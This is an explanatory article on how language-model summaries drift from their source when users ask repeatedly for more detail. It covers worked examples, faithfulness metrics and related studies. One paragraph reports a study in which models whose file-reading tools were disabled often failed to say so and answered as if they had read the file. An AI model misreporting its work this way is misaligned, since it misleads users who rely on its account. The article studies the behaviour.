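# Why language-model summaries drift from their source when asked repeatedly for more detail

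## What happens when a summary is expanded again and again

Large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. People often use them to summarise a document (the source). If the summary is too thin, the user may ask for more detail, sometimes several times. The longer versions can read as smoothly as the first, but they can also contain claims with no basis in the source and, occasionally, whole topics that the source never mentions. Drift is a fall in agreement with the source from one version to the next, or from the start of a long summary to its end.

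Even the first summary may contain errors. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, each written by a model after a single request for a concise summary. About 15% of the sentences either conflicted with the source or were supported by neither the source nor outside knowledge. The rate varied widely by model, from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% for GPT-5 to 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, all of which are now older models.

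### A report with 40 facts

Suppose a town council publishes a twelve-page report on a one-year trial of free evening buses, and the report contains 40 facts that a reader could check. A user gives it to a chatbot, asks for a summary, and then types "more detail" three times. Each request and the summary it produces make one round, so there are four rounds. A claim, which many papers call an "atomic fact", is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can check by itself. The four summaries contain 8, 16, 30 and 60 claims.

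| Version | Sample claim | What the report contains | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 claims) | The trial ran for twelve months. | Start and end dates, twelve months apart | Supported |
| 1 | Evening trips rose from 410 to 560 a night. | The same two figures | Supported |
| 2 (16 claims) | Evening trips rose by more than a third. | The figures 410 and 560 | Inferred, and supported |
| 3 (30 claims) | November's cancellations put some passengers off. | 37 cancellations, and slightly fewer trips in December | Inferred, but only a guess |
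| 3 | Tallinn has let its residents ride free since 2013. | Nothing about Tallinn | True of the world, absent from the report |
| 4 (60 claims) | Shopkeepers near the station reported higher evening takings. | Nothing about shops | Invented |
| 4 | Route 9 gained the most passengers. | Route 4 gained the most | Contradiction |
| 4 | Cities need clear parking rules for electric scooters. | Nothing about scooters | Off the subject |

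Suppose the report supports all 8 claims in the first version, all 16 in the second, 26 of 30 (87%) in the third and 38 of 60 (63%) in the fourth. The fourth version has the most supported claims but is also the least reliable. Between the third and the fourth, the user gains 12 supported claims and 18 unsupported ones, and nothing in the prose distinguishes them.

### How a chatbot writes the fourth version

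A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A summary of 60 claims takes many hundreds of these steps.

The text that the model can draw on at each step is its context, which includes the reply it is still writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this as a kind of working memory. The model also draws on facts that it absorbed while learning to predict text and that remain in its numerical settings, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls "parametric memory". Content from both sources can mix freely in the same reply. If the fourth version reaches a sentence that begins "Other cities that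 have tried free buses include", the model has to name a city next. The council's report names none, so the name can only come from training or from chance.

By round four, the context holds the report, the user's four requests, the three earlier summaries and any standing instructions from the chatbot's maker. Many recent models also write working notes before they reply, and some keep those notes in the context for later rounds. The three summaries contain 8, 16 and 30 claims, 54 in all, though many repeat one another. So before the model starts version four, the context already contains more of the model's own claims than the report has facts. The chat format marks the summaries as earlier replies, but no label shows which of their claims came from the report. The sentence about Tallinn, in version three, is as available for reuse as any line of the report.

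The request is also vague. "More detail" could mean more of what the report contains, or more about evening buses in general. A human assistant might ask which was meant, or might hand the report back and point out that the summary already covers nearly all of it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and researchers usually measure it as the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Factuality is agreement with the world. Summaries that fail at one often fail at the other. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts both the article and the facts.

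The Tallinn claim is factual but unfaithful, and a summary can also be faithful but false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used documents with a core claim that could be false, and its grading rules count a summary as faithful when it reproduces that claim at full strength. A summary that weakens or corrects the claim without saying so fails. By the same rule, if the council's accountants got the cost of the trial wrong, a faithful summary repeats their mistake.

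A claim can depart from the source by contradicting it or by being unsupported, meaning that it neither appears in the source nor follows from it, even if it is true. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a contradiction in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. In a short chat, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address, but in the model's summary, Robert agrees to help by providing the address. Contradictions are less common than unsupported claims, which accounted for about 12 percentage points of the 15% of sentences that Ding and colleagues found to be bad. Unsupported claims are also harder to catch. A reader can check the claim about Route 9 against the page on Route 9, but would have to read all twelve pages to be sure that they never mention shopkeepers.

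Inference makes it harder to tell supported details from invented ones. The claim that trips rose by more than a third follows from 410 and 560 by arithmetic, but the claim that the cancellations put passengers off is only plausible. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call such guesses "circumstantial inference". In one of their examples, two people discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 refers to "their son", which is likely but never stated in the conversation. These inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller summarising model. The harm depends on the setting. A wrong guess about a family tie is usually harmless, and Ferracane and colleagues contrast it with a summary that infers diabetes from a doctor and patient's talk about blood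 sugar.

Researchers differ in what they count as faithful to the source. Under the grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a claim is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails it, and any doubt counts against the summary. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) also allow reasonable implications and generalisations if the original meaning supports them. The same summary can therefore get different faithfulness scores under the two standards, so comparisons between studies have to account for this difference.

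### Why a true addition still counts

It may seem harsh to mark the Tallinn sentence as a fault. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They argue that checking a summary against its source alone treats useful background the same as fabrication, which is unfair to human writers because they more often add background on purpose. They compared human summaries with those of five models on five collections of documents, and the results for one collection support this argument. That collection was science news, and writers were invited to explain technical terms. The human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the source, but recovered when the checkers also consulted outside knowledge.

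That argument holds when the request invites background, but the user with the bus report asked for more detail about a document and will take each sentence as an account of what is in it. If they then tell a meeting that the council's report cites Tallinn as a precedent, they will be wrong, even though Tallinn's buses are free to residents. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, treats poor grounding in the supplied documents as often the more pressing problem there, because staff typically work from specific materials. The summary also presents the Tallinn and shopkeeper claims with equal confidence, so a user who learns to trust the first has no reason to doubt the second.

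A sentence that openly presents Tallinn as an outside comparison would do little harm, although the claim would still be unsupported. Ding and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, for sentences that follow from the document only when it is combined with outside knowledge. In their example, a golfer collects his sixth green jacket in the source and has won the Masters Tournament six times in the summary. The summary is correct, but only a reader who knows what the jacket stands for can confirm it. About 9% of the sentences in their collection fell into this category.

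### Whether the model still has the source

A summary can drift even when the whole source is still in the chatbot's context. Users who notice a strange claim often suspect that the chatbot has "forgotten" the document, and sometimes the text is no longer in the context or was never there.

A short report normally stays in the model's context in full. Most current Claude models accept a context of a million tokens. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages. At that rate, the twelve-page bus report would fill less than 1% of a million-token context, and four rounds of summaries would not come close to pushing it out. The model may still use the report poorly, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, an effect engineers call "context rot".

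With longer documents or conversations, part of the source may be missing, sometimes from the moment of upload. According to OpenAI's guide, when given a single long file, ChatGPT Enterprise places only the first 110,000 tokens in the context. It sends the rest to a search index and fetches passages that seem relevant to each question, an approach that can work poorly for summarising very large documents, according to the same guide. Files can be much longer than 110,000 tokens, as OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives the limit as 2 million. LibreChat, an open-source chat program, has a token limit for one way of attaching files and drops anything beyond it without warning, according to its *Upload as Text*.

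The model can also lose access to the source later in the conversation. When the context fills up, some chat programs discard the oldest text first, which is usually the document being discussed. Others use compaction, which replaces the original text with the model's summary of the conversation so far. That summary may omit details, and when the user then asks for more detail, the model can read only a condensed version of the source. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a hospital system in Japan that puts either the full text of an attachment or none of it into the context, so that the model does not answer as if it had read a whole document when it has read only part. Separate tools handle files that do not fit.

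Sometimes the model never received the source, because an upload failed or a link did not open. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks that depended on an attached file, with every tool for reading it disabled. The share of responses that failed to report the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Newer models do better on a related test, which used 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported in the notes *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

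The main experiments on drift give the model the full source. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave four fairly small models sources of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For most of the models, faithfulness still fell towards the end of long summaries, so missing text cannot fully explain the drift. Tests of long conversations often supply no document. *HALLUHARD* (2026), for instance, checks a model's claims against the web sources the model cites, so it provides evidence about long exchanges but only indirect evidence about summaries.

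### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a model departs from a source that it can still read, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that the model runs out of material it can state reliably while the request still calls for more. Another is that attention, the weights by which a model draws on earlier pieces of text, may shift from the source to the model's own sentences as those accumulate. Early errors may also lead to later ones, since a mistake in version two is part of the context for versions three and four. Finally, training may be at fault. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that scoring by accuracy alone favours a guess over an admission of uncertainty, and a model that has learned to guess will seldom reply that the document contains no further detail.

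## How faithfulness to a long document is measured

To test these explanations, researchers need a way to score a summary against its source. A single verdict on the whole summary does not show where the errors are, and the people who give such verdicts often miss them. *Averaging Bias* compares human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. In four collections, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had judged faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator rechecked 78 of these sentences against the sources and agreed with the models on 61.

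### Scoring claim by claim

Many studies of long summaries score each claim separately. A language model splits the summary into claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. A program cuts the source into passages and may select the ones most similar to the claim. A checker model then estimates how well each passage supports the claim. The program averages the results over a sentence, a section or the whole summary.

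Yang and colleagues give a claim the score of its best passage, and a sentence the mean score of its claims. Write *M*(*d*, *a*) for the checker's score for passage *d* and claim *a*, from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. Then, for a source with passages *D* and a sentence *s* with *n* claims:

score(*a*) = the largest value of *M*(*d*, *a*) over all passages *d* in *D*

faithfulness(*s*) = [score(*a*₁) + score(*a*₂) + … + score(*a*ₙ)] ÷ *n*

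Taking the best passage makes sense because a source has to state something only once to support it.

Suppose the fourth version of the bus summary contains this sentence: "Evening trips rose from 410 to 560 a night, Route 9 gained the most passengers, and shopkeepers near the station reported higher evening takings." It splits into three claims. The table gives invented checker scores for three passages of the council's report.

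| Claim | Introduction | Passenger counts | Results by route | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening trips rose from 410 to 560 a night. | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Route 9 gained the most passengers. | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shopkeepers near the station reported higher evening takings. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The sentence scores (0.97 + 0.08 + 0.03) ÷ 3 = 0.36. The contradiction about Route 9 and the invention about shopkeepers get almost the same score because the checker measures only support, and the source supports neither claim. Counting contradictions separately requires a checker with a third label.

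A faithfulness score also depends on whether it is averaged by sentence or by claim. If a summary has one sentence with a single supported claim and another with four unsupported claims, it is 50% faithful by sentence but 20% faithful by claim. Averaging by sentence therefore gives too little weight to errors in sentences with many claims, which requests for more detail tend to produce.

Yang and colleagues used MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model introduced by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024). Its training data targeted two common failures: overlooking one part of a claim and failing to combine evidence from several sentences. For part of that data, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported a given fact only when combined, then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the sentences gave a very similar document that no longer supported the fact.

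Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck and GPT-4 on ten collections of claims with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but the whole test cost $0.24 to run with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

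Splitting sentences into smaller claims did not clearly improve these results. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and MiniCheck's fell by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting is still worthwhile for studying drift because it lets researchers count errors and see which ones are new. It also seems to introduce few mistakes. When Yang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, at least 96% of the extracted claims were in the summary.

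### Locating the errors within a summary

An average over a whole summary cannot show whether faithfulness falls as the text goes on. Yang and colleagues therefore cut each summary into five equal parts and average the claim scores within each part, *F*₁ to *F*₅. They then compare the last part with the rest, and call the difference "sensitivity":

sensitivity = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + *F*₃ + *F*₄) ÷ 4 − *F*₅

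For long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the five parts averaged 0.81, 0.82, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.75. The mean of the first four is 0.805, so the sensitivity is 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. A positive figure means the end of the summary is less faithful than the rest.

The automatic checker's figure may be too low. When people labelled claims from the same model's summaries, the sensitivity averaged 16.5 points, three times the checker's figure, and ranged from 6.75 to 24.5 points across eight source lengths.

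Sensitivity detects a drop in reliability only in the last fifth of a summary. A summary whose five parts score 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 has a sensitivity of zero, although it becomes much less reliable after the second part.

The semantic drift score, from Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, locates the turning point instead. It takes the claims in order and tries every place to cut the list in two. The best cut has mostly supported claims before it and mostly unsupported claims after it. For a list of *N* claims cut after claim *k*:

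drift score = the largest value, over all *k*, of ½ × [(supported claims in the first *k*) ÷ *k* + (unsupported claims in the rest) ÷ (*N* − *k*)]

Each side of the cut must contain at least *m* claims, where the researcher chooses *m*.

In this example, ten claims have the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means supported, and *m* is 2. A cut after the fourth claim has four supported claims out of four before it and four unsupported out of six after it, which gives (1.00 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.83. A cut after the sixth gives (0.83 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.79, and every other permitted cut scores lower. The drift score is therefore 0.83, and the drift point comes after the fourth claim. Without the minimum *m*, a cut after the ninth claim would also score 0.83, a misleading tie because only one unsupported claim follows that cut.

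A drift score of 1 means that every supported claim comes before every unsupported one. Spataru and colleagues expect about 0.5 when there is no clear separation, but short lists can score higher by chance because the score is taken at the cut that gives the highest value. Ten claims that alternate between supported and unsupported reach 0.62. To account for this, Spataru and colleagues estimated how often a random reordering of the same claims would score at least as high.

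The drift score also does not measure overall quality. A summary with no errors and a summary with nothing but errors both score 0.5, so the score means little without the share of supported claims. Spataru and colleagues developed it on biographies that models wrote without a source, which tended to start out accurate and become inaccurate later. Their labels therefore recorded whether claims were true, but the formula works just as well with labels that record whether a source supports them.

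### Other kinds of score

Older scores count the words a summary shares with one written by a person. They measure faithfulness poorly, because replacing "Route 4" with "Route 9" makes a sentence false but changes only one word.

Entailment models classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They are well suited to checking a summary against its source, but many accept only short texts, so a long source has to be entered in pieces. MiniCheck builds on this approach and merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one label.

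To compute a question-answering score, a model writes questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. The question "Which route gained the most passengers?" would produce "Route 9" from the bus summary and "Route 4" from the report. The same method can measure coverage, which *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of questions about the source that can be answered from the summary.

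A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, a claim and written instructions for deciding whether the source supports the claim. Judge models are flexible because the instructions can spell out any standard, but their accuracy varies a great deal. On the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, GPT-5 caught 71% of the unfaithful ones, and about 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. About 90% of the sentences DeepSeek-V3 flagged were unfaithful, but it caught only 21% of the unfaithful ones. A larger version of MiniCheck caught 26%. These are all older models, but the differences between them are a reason not to treat one model's verdict as the truth.

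### Human readers and whole books

Researchers usually test automatic scores against human labels, which are expensive for long sources because the labeller has to know the source well. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read the novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and were published in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged whether each claim was faithful to the book, giving reasons and quotations. A reader needed about 11 hours for the five summaries of one book, and the project cost $5,200.

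The readers judged 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries faithful, the highest rate among the five models, and 69% of those in Mixtral's, the lowest. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout.

Kim and colleagues then tried to replace the readers with judge models, using 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of them unfaithful. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge catches most of the unfaithful claims and raises few false alarms. Claude 3 Opus, with the whole book in its context, scored 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book, 0.25 with five passages found by a search, and 0.26 with the readers' own quotations. Even though the readers knew the book, their quotations often left out context that the judge needed.

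Later work has refined the method. *VeriTrail* (2025) reuses 22 of the books with newly extracted claims, and derives the new labels from the original readers' verdicts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) arranges facts from a novel in a tree, from broad points down to details, and has a judge model check each level separately. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) applies claim-by-claim scoring to the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and scores support and coverage separately.

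### How automatic scores fail on long sources

A summary's faithfulness score should stay the same when the summary is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested whether it does, using human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens.

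GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep it faithful. It paraphrased the text, simplified the sentences, swapped in synonyms, narrowed the vocabulary, shortened the summary, and rephrased statements as equivalent negatives ("not expensive" for "cheap"). In the seventh, it inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

Mujahid and colleagues then compared six automatic scores before and after the summaries were rewritten. SummaC-ZS, SummaC-Conv and AlignScore are based on entailment and related methods. BARTScore estimates how probable the summary is given the source, and UniEval has a model answer a set of evaluation questions. The sixth score came from the larger version of MiniCheck. The table shows the average scores for the legal summaries under four of the seven rewrites.

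| Score | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Equivalent negatives | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

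The negated sentences caused the largest drops in score, but they are also the weakest evidence. In a separate check, an entailment model classified 54% to 68% of them as contradicting the original summary, against at most about 5% for any other rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That may be true of some, but their printed example changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics to say that they do not, and a checker ought to give that a lower score.

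The paraphrases are more convincing because the same entailment model found contradictions in only 0.4% of the legal ones. AlignScore still fell by 14 points and SummaC-Conv by 12, while MiniCheck barely changed.

MiniCheck scored the untouched legal summaries at 0.84, the story summaries at 0.56 and the computer science summaries at 0.32. Nobody labelled these summaries for faithfulness, so some of the gap may be real, but it seems unlikely that people summarise court judgments so much more faithfully than research papers. Scores also depend on how much source text the checker is given. When Mujahid and colleagues matched each sentence of the legal summaries with single sentences from the source, AlignScore averaged 0.36. Adding two neighbouring sentences on either side raised the average for the same summaries to 0.64.

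A score of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning. Scores are safest to compare between versions of a summary of the same document, with the same checker and settings. Even then, a change in style between versions could shift the score a little.

Single errors in long summaries are especially hard to find. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) took expert summaries of book chapters of about 5,100 tokens and used GPT-4o to insert one false or unsupported sentence into roughly half of them. They then tested whether GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, could identify the summaries that contained an error. Its balanced accuracy was 57%, and a method that used the same model to check claims one at a time reached 54%.

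Arithmetic may explain part of the second result. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of faithful claims, it will reject at least one claim in 55% of error-free summaries that contain 40 claims each. The same false alarms would lower an average over claims by only two points.

### Claims that are hard to judge

Ding and colleagues found that 61% of the summary sentences in their collection restated something in the source, another 13% followed from it without restating it, and a further 9% needed outside knowledge. The same summaries are therefore 61% faithful if a judge accepts only explicit statements, 74% if it also accepts what follows from them, and 83% if it accepts outside knowledge too. The judge instructions for the novels in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework* are at the strict end of this range, and a judge following them would reject the claim that evening trips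 rose by more than a third.

Splitting a claim can also hide a bad inference. The third bus summary claimed that November's cancellations had put some passengers off. A careless split would produce "There were cancellations in November" and "Some passengers stopped using the buses". The report supports the first and gives some grounds for the second, but neither includes the doubtful part, that one caused the other. *CLIPPER* (2025) guards against this by checking the relationship between the parts of a claim as well as the parts themselves. In one of its examples, Jenny cooks breakfast for Mo, and Mo feels hungry and sad, but the story never connects the two, so the claim that she cooks because of his feelings fails.

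Added background also makes faithfulness hard to measure. The rating guidelines that Liu and colleagues used in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* let raters look up general knowledge that the source assumes. The Tallinn sentence should fail that test, since a report on one town's buses doesn't assume any knowledge of Tallinn. But the guidelines also give full marks if every claim is accurate and confirmed by either the source or a credible outside reference, which would let the sentence pass. In Ding and colleagues' tests, judge models likewise classed most sentences that depended on outside knowledge as faithful. A study that relies on such a judge will miss drift that consists of true claims from outside the source. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by putting such claims in a separate category.

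The support for some claims is scattered over many pages. "Every route except Route 7 gained passengers" may be correct, but if the report describes each route on a separate page, no single passage can confirm it, and a score based on the best passage will be too low. Tang and colleagues assumed that one document would suffice for each claim, and they note that their test collections did not require evidence from widely separated places. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* makes a similar assumption, accepting a fact if any one section of the record fully supports it.

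This weakness could be mistaken for drift. Summaries often end with general conclusions that rest on the whole document, and a passage-by-passage checker would mark those down even if they were right. But Yang and colleagues' human labels suggest that the checker isn't the only cause of the fall in faithfulness at the end, because people found a larger fall than the checker did.

Vague claims are hard to refute. For example, "The trial had a mixed effect on the community" is compatible with almost any report. One reader in Kim and colleagues' study could have cited 20 or 30 quotations for some general statements. Another knew at once whether a claim about the "scars of colonialism" was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Half of the unfaithful claims analysed in the study needed indirect reasoning to refute, because the book did not directly deny them.

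Mujahid and colleagues found that automatic scores also depend on how much of the source a claim resembles. As that share grew, scores fell for the legal judgments and, less strongly, for the stories. But many of the scores rose for the computer science papers, perhaps because several papers made the same point.

Padding with vague sentences can also inflate a score. If the fourth bus summary contained ten more sentences like the one about a mixed effect, and a judge accepted them all, its faithfulness would rise from 63% to 69% without the user learning anything. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) offers a remedy for summaries of stories by adding two labels to "supported" and "unsupported", one for ambiguous claims and one for commentary that is subjective by nature. Leaving commentary out of the score, and reporting how much of it there was, would keep padding from raising the score.

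### Scoring drift from round to round

Sensitivity and the drift score describe changes within one text. To follow a summary through several requests for more detail, researchers need to score every version. A faithfulness score for the whole version changes too slowly, because it combines the new claims with older ones that were mostly faithful.

In the bus example, suppose each version keeps every claim from the previous one and adds more. Suppose also that a reader has marked 20 of the report's 40 facts as important. Coverage is the share of those 20 facts that a version includes.

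| Version | All claims supported | New claims supported | Important facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 2 | 16 of 16 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 3 | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 4 | 38 of 60 (63%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The fourth version is 63% faithful overall, but only 40% of the claims added by the last request are in the report. The overall score is higher because it also counts the older claims, which make up half of the version and are 87% faithful (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.63).

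The more supported claims a summary already contains, the less an unsupported addition lowers its overall score. If a summary has 90 claims, all supported, and the next round adds ten, of which only four are supported, the new material is 40% faithful but the whole summary scores 94%. A study that reported only the overall score would find almost no drift.

The whole-version score is still useful because it measures the faithfulness of the text the user ends up with. But it counts an error again in every version that repeats it, as when the fourth bus summary repeats the four unsupported claims of the third. The score for new claims counts each error once, in the round where it first appears, so it better shows the effect of a particular request.

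Coverage shows whether the additions included important facts. In the bus example, the last request added one more important fact and 18 unsupported claims. Coverage also reveals when a model stays faithful by adding nothing. A model that answered every request by repeating version two would score 100% for faithfulness but never exceed 70% coverage. The list of important facts has to stay the same for every version so that the scores are comparable.

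A further check identifies the new claims in each round. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* uses a single checker both to test facts against the patient's record and to see which facts two summaries share. The same approach works between rounds if the checker compares each claim with all the earlier versions and counts it as new when none of them fully supports it. A reworded claim then counts as old, while a claim that changes "Route 4" to "Route 9" counts as new. Checking all the earlier versions, not just the latest, prevents a claim that disappears and returns from counting as new twice.

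Checkers that miss errors will still make the additions look more faithful than they are. Suppose a checker catches unsupported claims at the rate GPT-5 caught unfaithful sentences in Ding and colleagues' study, and raises no false alarms. It would find about 13 of the 18 unsupported claims added in version four and rate the new claims 57% faithful instead of 40%. At the rate of the larger MiniCheck model, it would find about 5 and rate them 83% faithful. Researchers could estimate this error and correct for it by labelling a sample of the new claims by hand.

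## The view that reliable material runs out

A document contains a limited number of facts, but a user can keep asking for more detail after a summary has used nearly all of them. On this view, the model meets those requests by adding background knowledge, guesses and invented details, so the summary can drift even if the model reads the source correctly.

### The limit set by the source

Suppose a source holds *S* distinct facts, a summary makes *N* distinct claims, and each supported claim needs a fact of its own. The source can then support at most *S* claims. For any summary with more claims than the source has facts:

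faithfulness ≤ *S* ÷ *N*

The council's report has 40 facts, so at most 67% of the claims in a 60-claim summary can be faithful. With 80 claims, the limit is 50%. These limits are the same for a better model, because the report still has only 40 facts.

The limit is lower still for the newest claims. The third bus summary contained 26 supported claims, which left 14 of the report's facts unused. The fourth added 30 claims, so the report could support at most 14 of them, or 47%. It supported 12, so even a model that used every remaining fact would have done only slightly better.

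The limit is less fixed than the formula suggests, because *S* depends on what a judge accepts as following from the source. If the report gives passenger counts for ten routes, a model can compare them in pairs and produce 45 true statements, such as "Route 4 carried more passengers than Route 2". A lenient judge would accept them all, and the summary could grow well past 40 claims without becoming less faithful. But few readers would want these comparisons, so in practice a model runs out of material worth stating before it runs out of statements the source supports.

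Long sources also hold far more than a summary is likely to use. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* extracted more than 22,000 key facts from 16 novels, about 1,400 per book. Kim and colleagues had readers check summaries of novels that averaged only 24 claims each, and nearly all of the summaries contained errors. Running out of reliable material cannot explain those errors. It also cannot explain the four unsupported claims in the third bus summary, because the model had not yet used 24 of the report's 40 facts when it began writing that summary.

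### Why drift can begin before the limit

A fuller version of the view is that the model uses the prominent facts first because they are easier to find and use. By the later rounds, the remaining facts are minor, scattered or hard to interpret, so a plausible guess can be a more probable continuation than the next real detail.

There is good evidence that models start with the prominent facts. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares summaries by 13 models of clinical trial abstracts, meeting transcripts and sections of research papers, written in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. It measures which questions about each document can be answered from its summaries. Even the 10-word summaries of trial abstracts tended to give the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared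 mainly at 100 words or more.

Even the longest summaries left out some content. The abstracts averaged 290 words, and at 200 words GPT-4o's summaries contained about 81% of the claims needed to answer the questions, against 71% for Llama 3.1. When the same model summarised a document several times, the longer summaries agreed slightly less on what to include. The researchers suggest that each document has a tail of less important topics that a summary may or may not include.

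Details are also much more likely to be missing when the source is a whole book. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework*, models received an entire novel and a question about one part of it. For questions about the plot, six models' answers included 77% to 95% of the relevant themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting points and only 15% to 38% of the fine details. Details from the middle of the book suffered most. Longer answers did not include more of the key facts (the correlation between length and the share included was −0.07). Some of these omissions may be sensible, since a summary is supposed to leave details out, but the longer answers evidently used their extra words for something other than key facts.

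The same study gives little support to the other half of the argument, that the remaining facts are harder to state correctly. It scored the faithfulness of sentences according to the kind of key fact they expressed. Analytical questions were about deeper meaning, and narrative questions were about events.

| What the sentence expressed | Analytical questions | Narrative questions |
|---|---|---|
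| A theme | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| A supporting point | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| A fine detail | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No key fact | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Sentences about fine details were at least as faithful as sentences about themes. The least faithful sentences were those not tied to any key fact. If the models were running out of reliable material, they replaced the minor facts with something else more than they garbled them.

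However, the method exaggerates the gap. The judge model received only the passage of about 4,000 tokens that the question was based on, and the key facts came from the same passage. A correct sentence from another chapter would match no key fact and also count as unfaithful.

The faithfulness of sentences that matched no key fact also depended on the model. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason before answering included about 7 percentage points fewer of the key facts than the standard version, but its unmatched sentences were 25 points more faithful.

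### Longer texts written from memory

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether reliable material runs out. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Some were biographies of 183 people, and the rest described 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The model wrote from memory, without a source. An automatic checker split each text into claims, looked for support in Wikipedia, and searched Google for any claim it could not confirm there.

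The share of supported claims, which Zhao and colleagues call factual precision, fell as the texts got longer. For biographies, it fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, and for the other subjects, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

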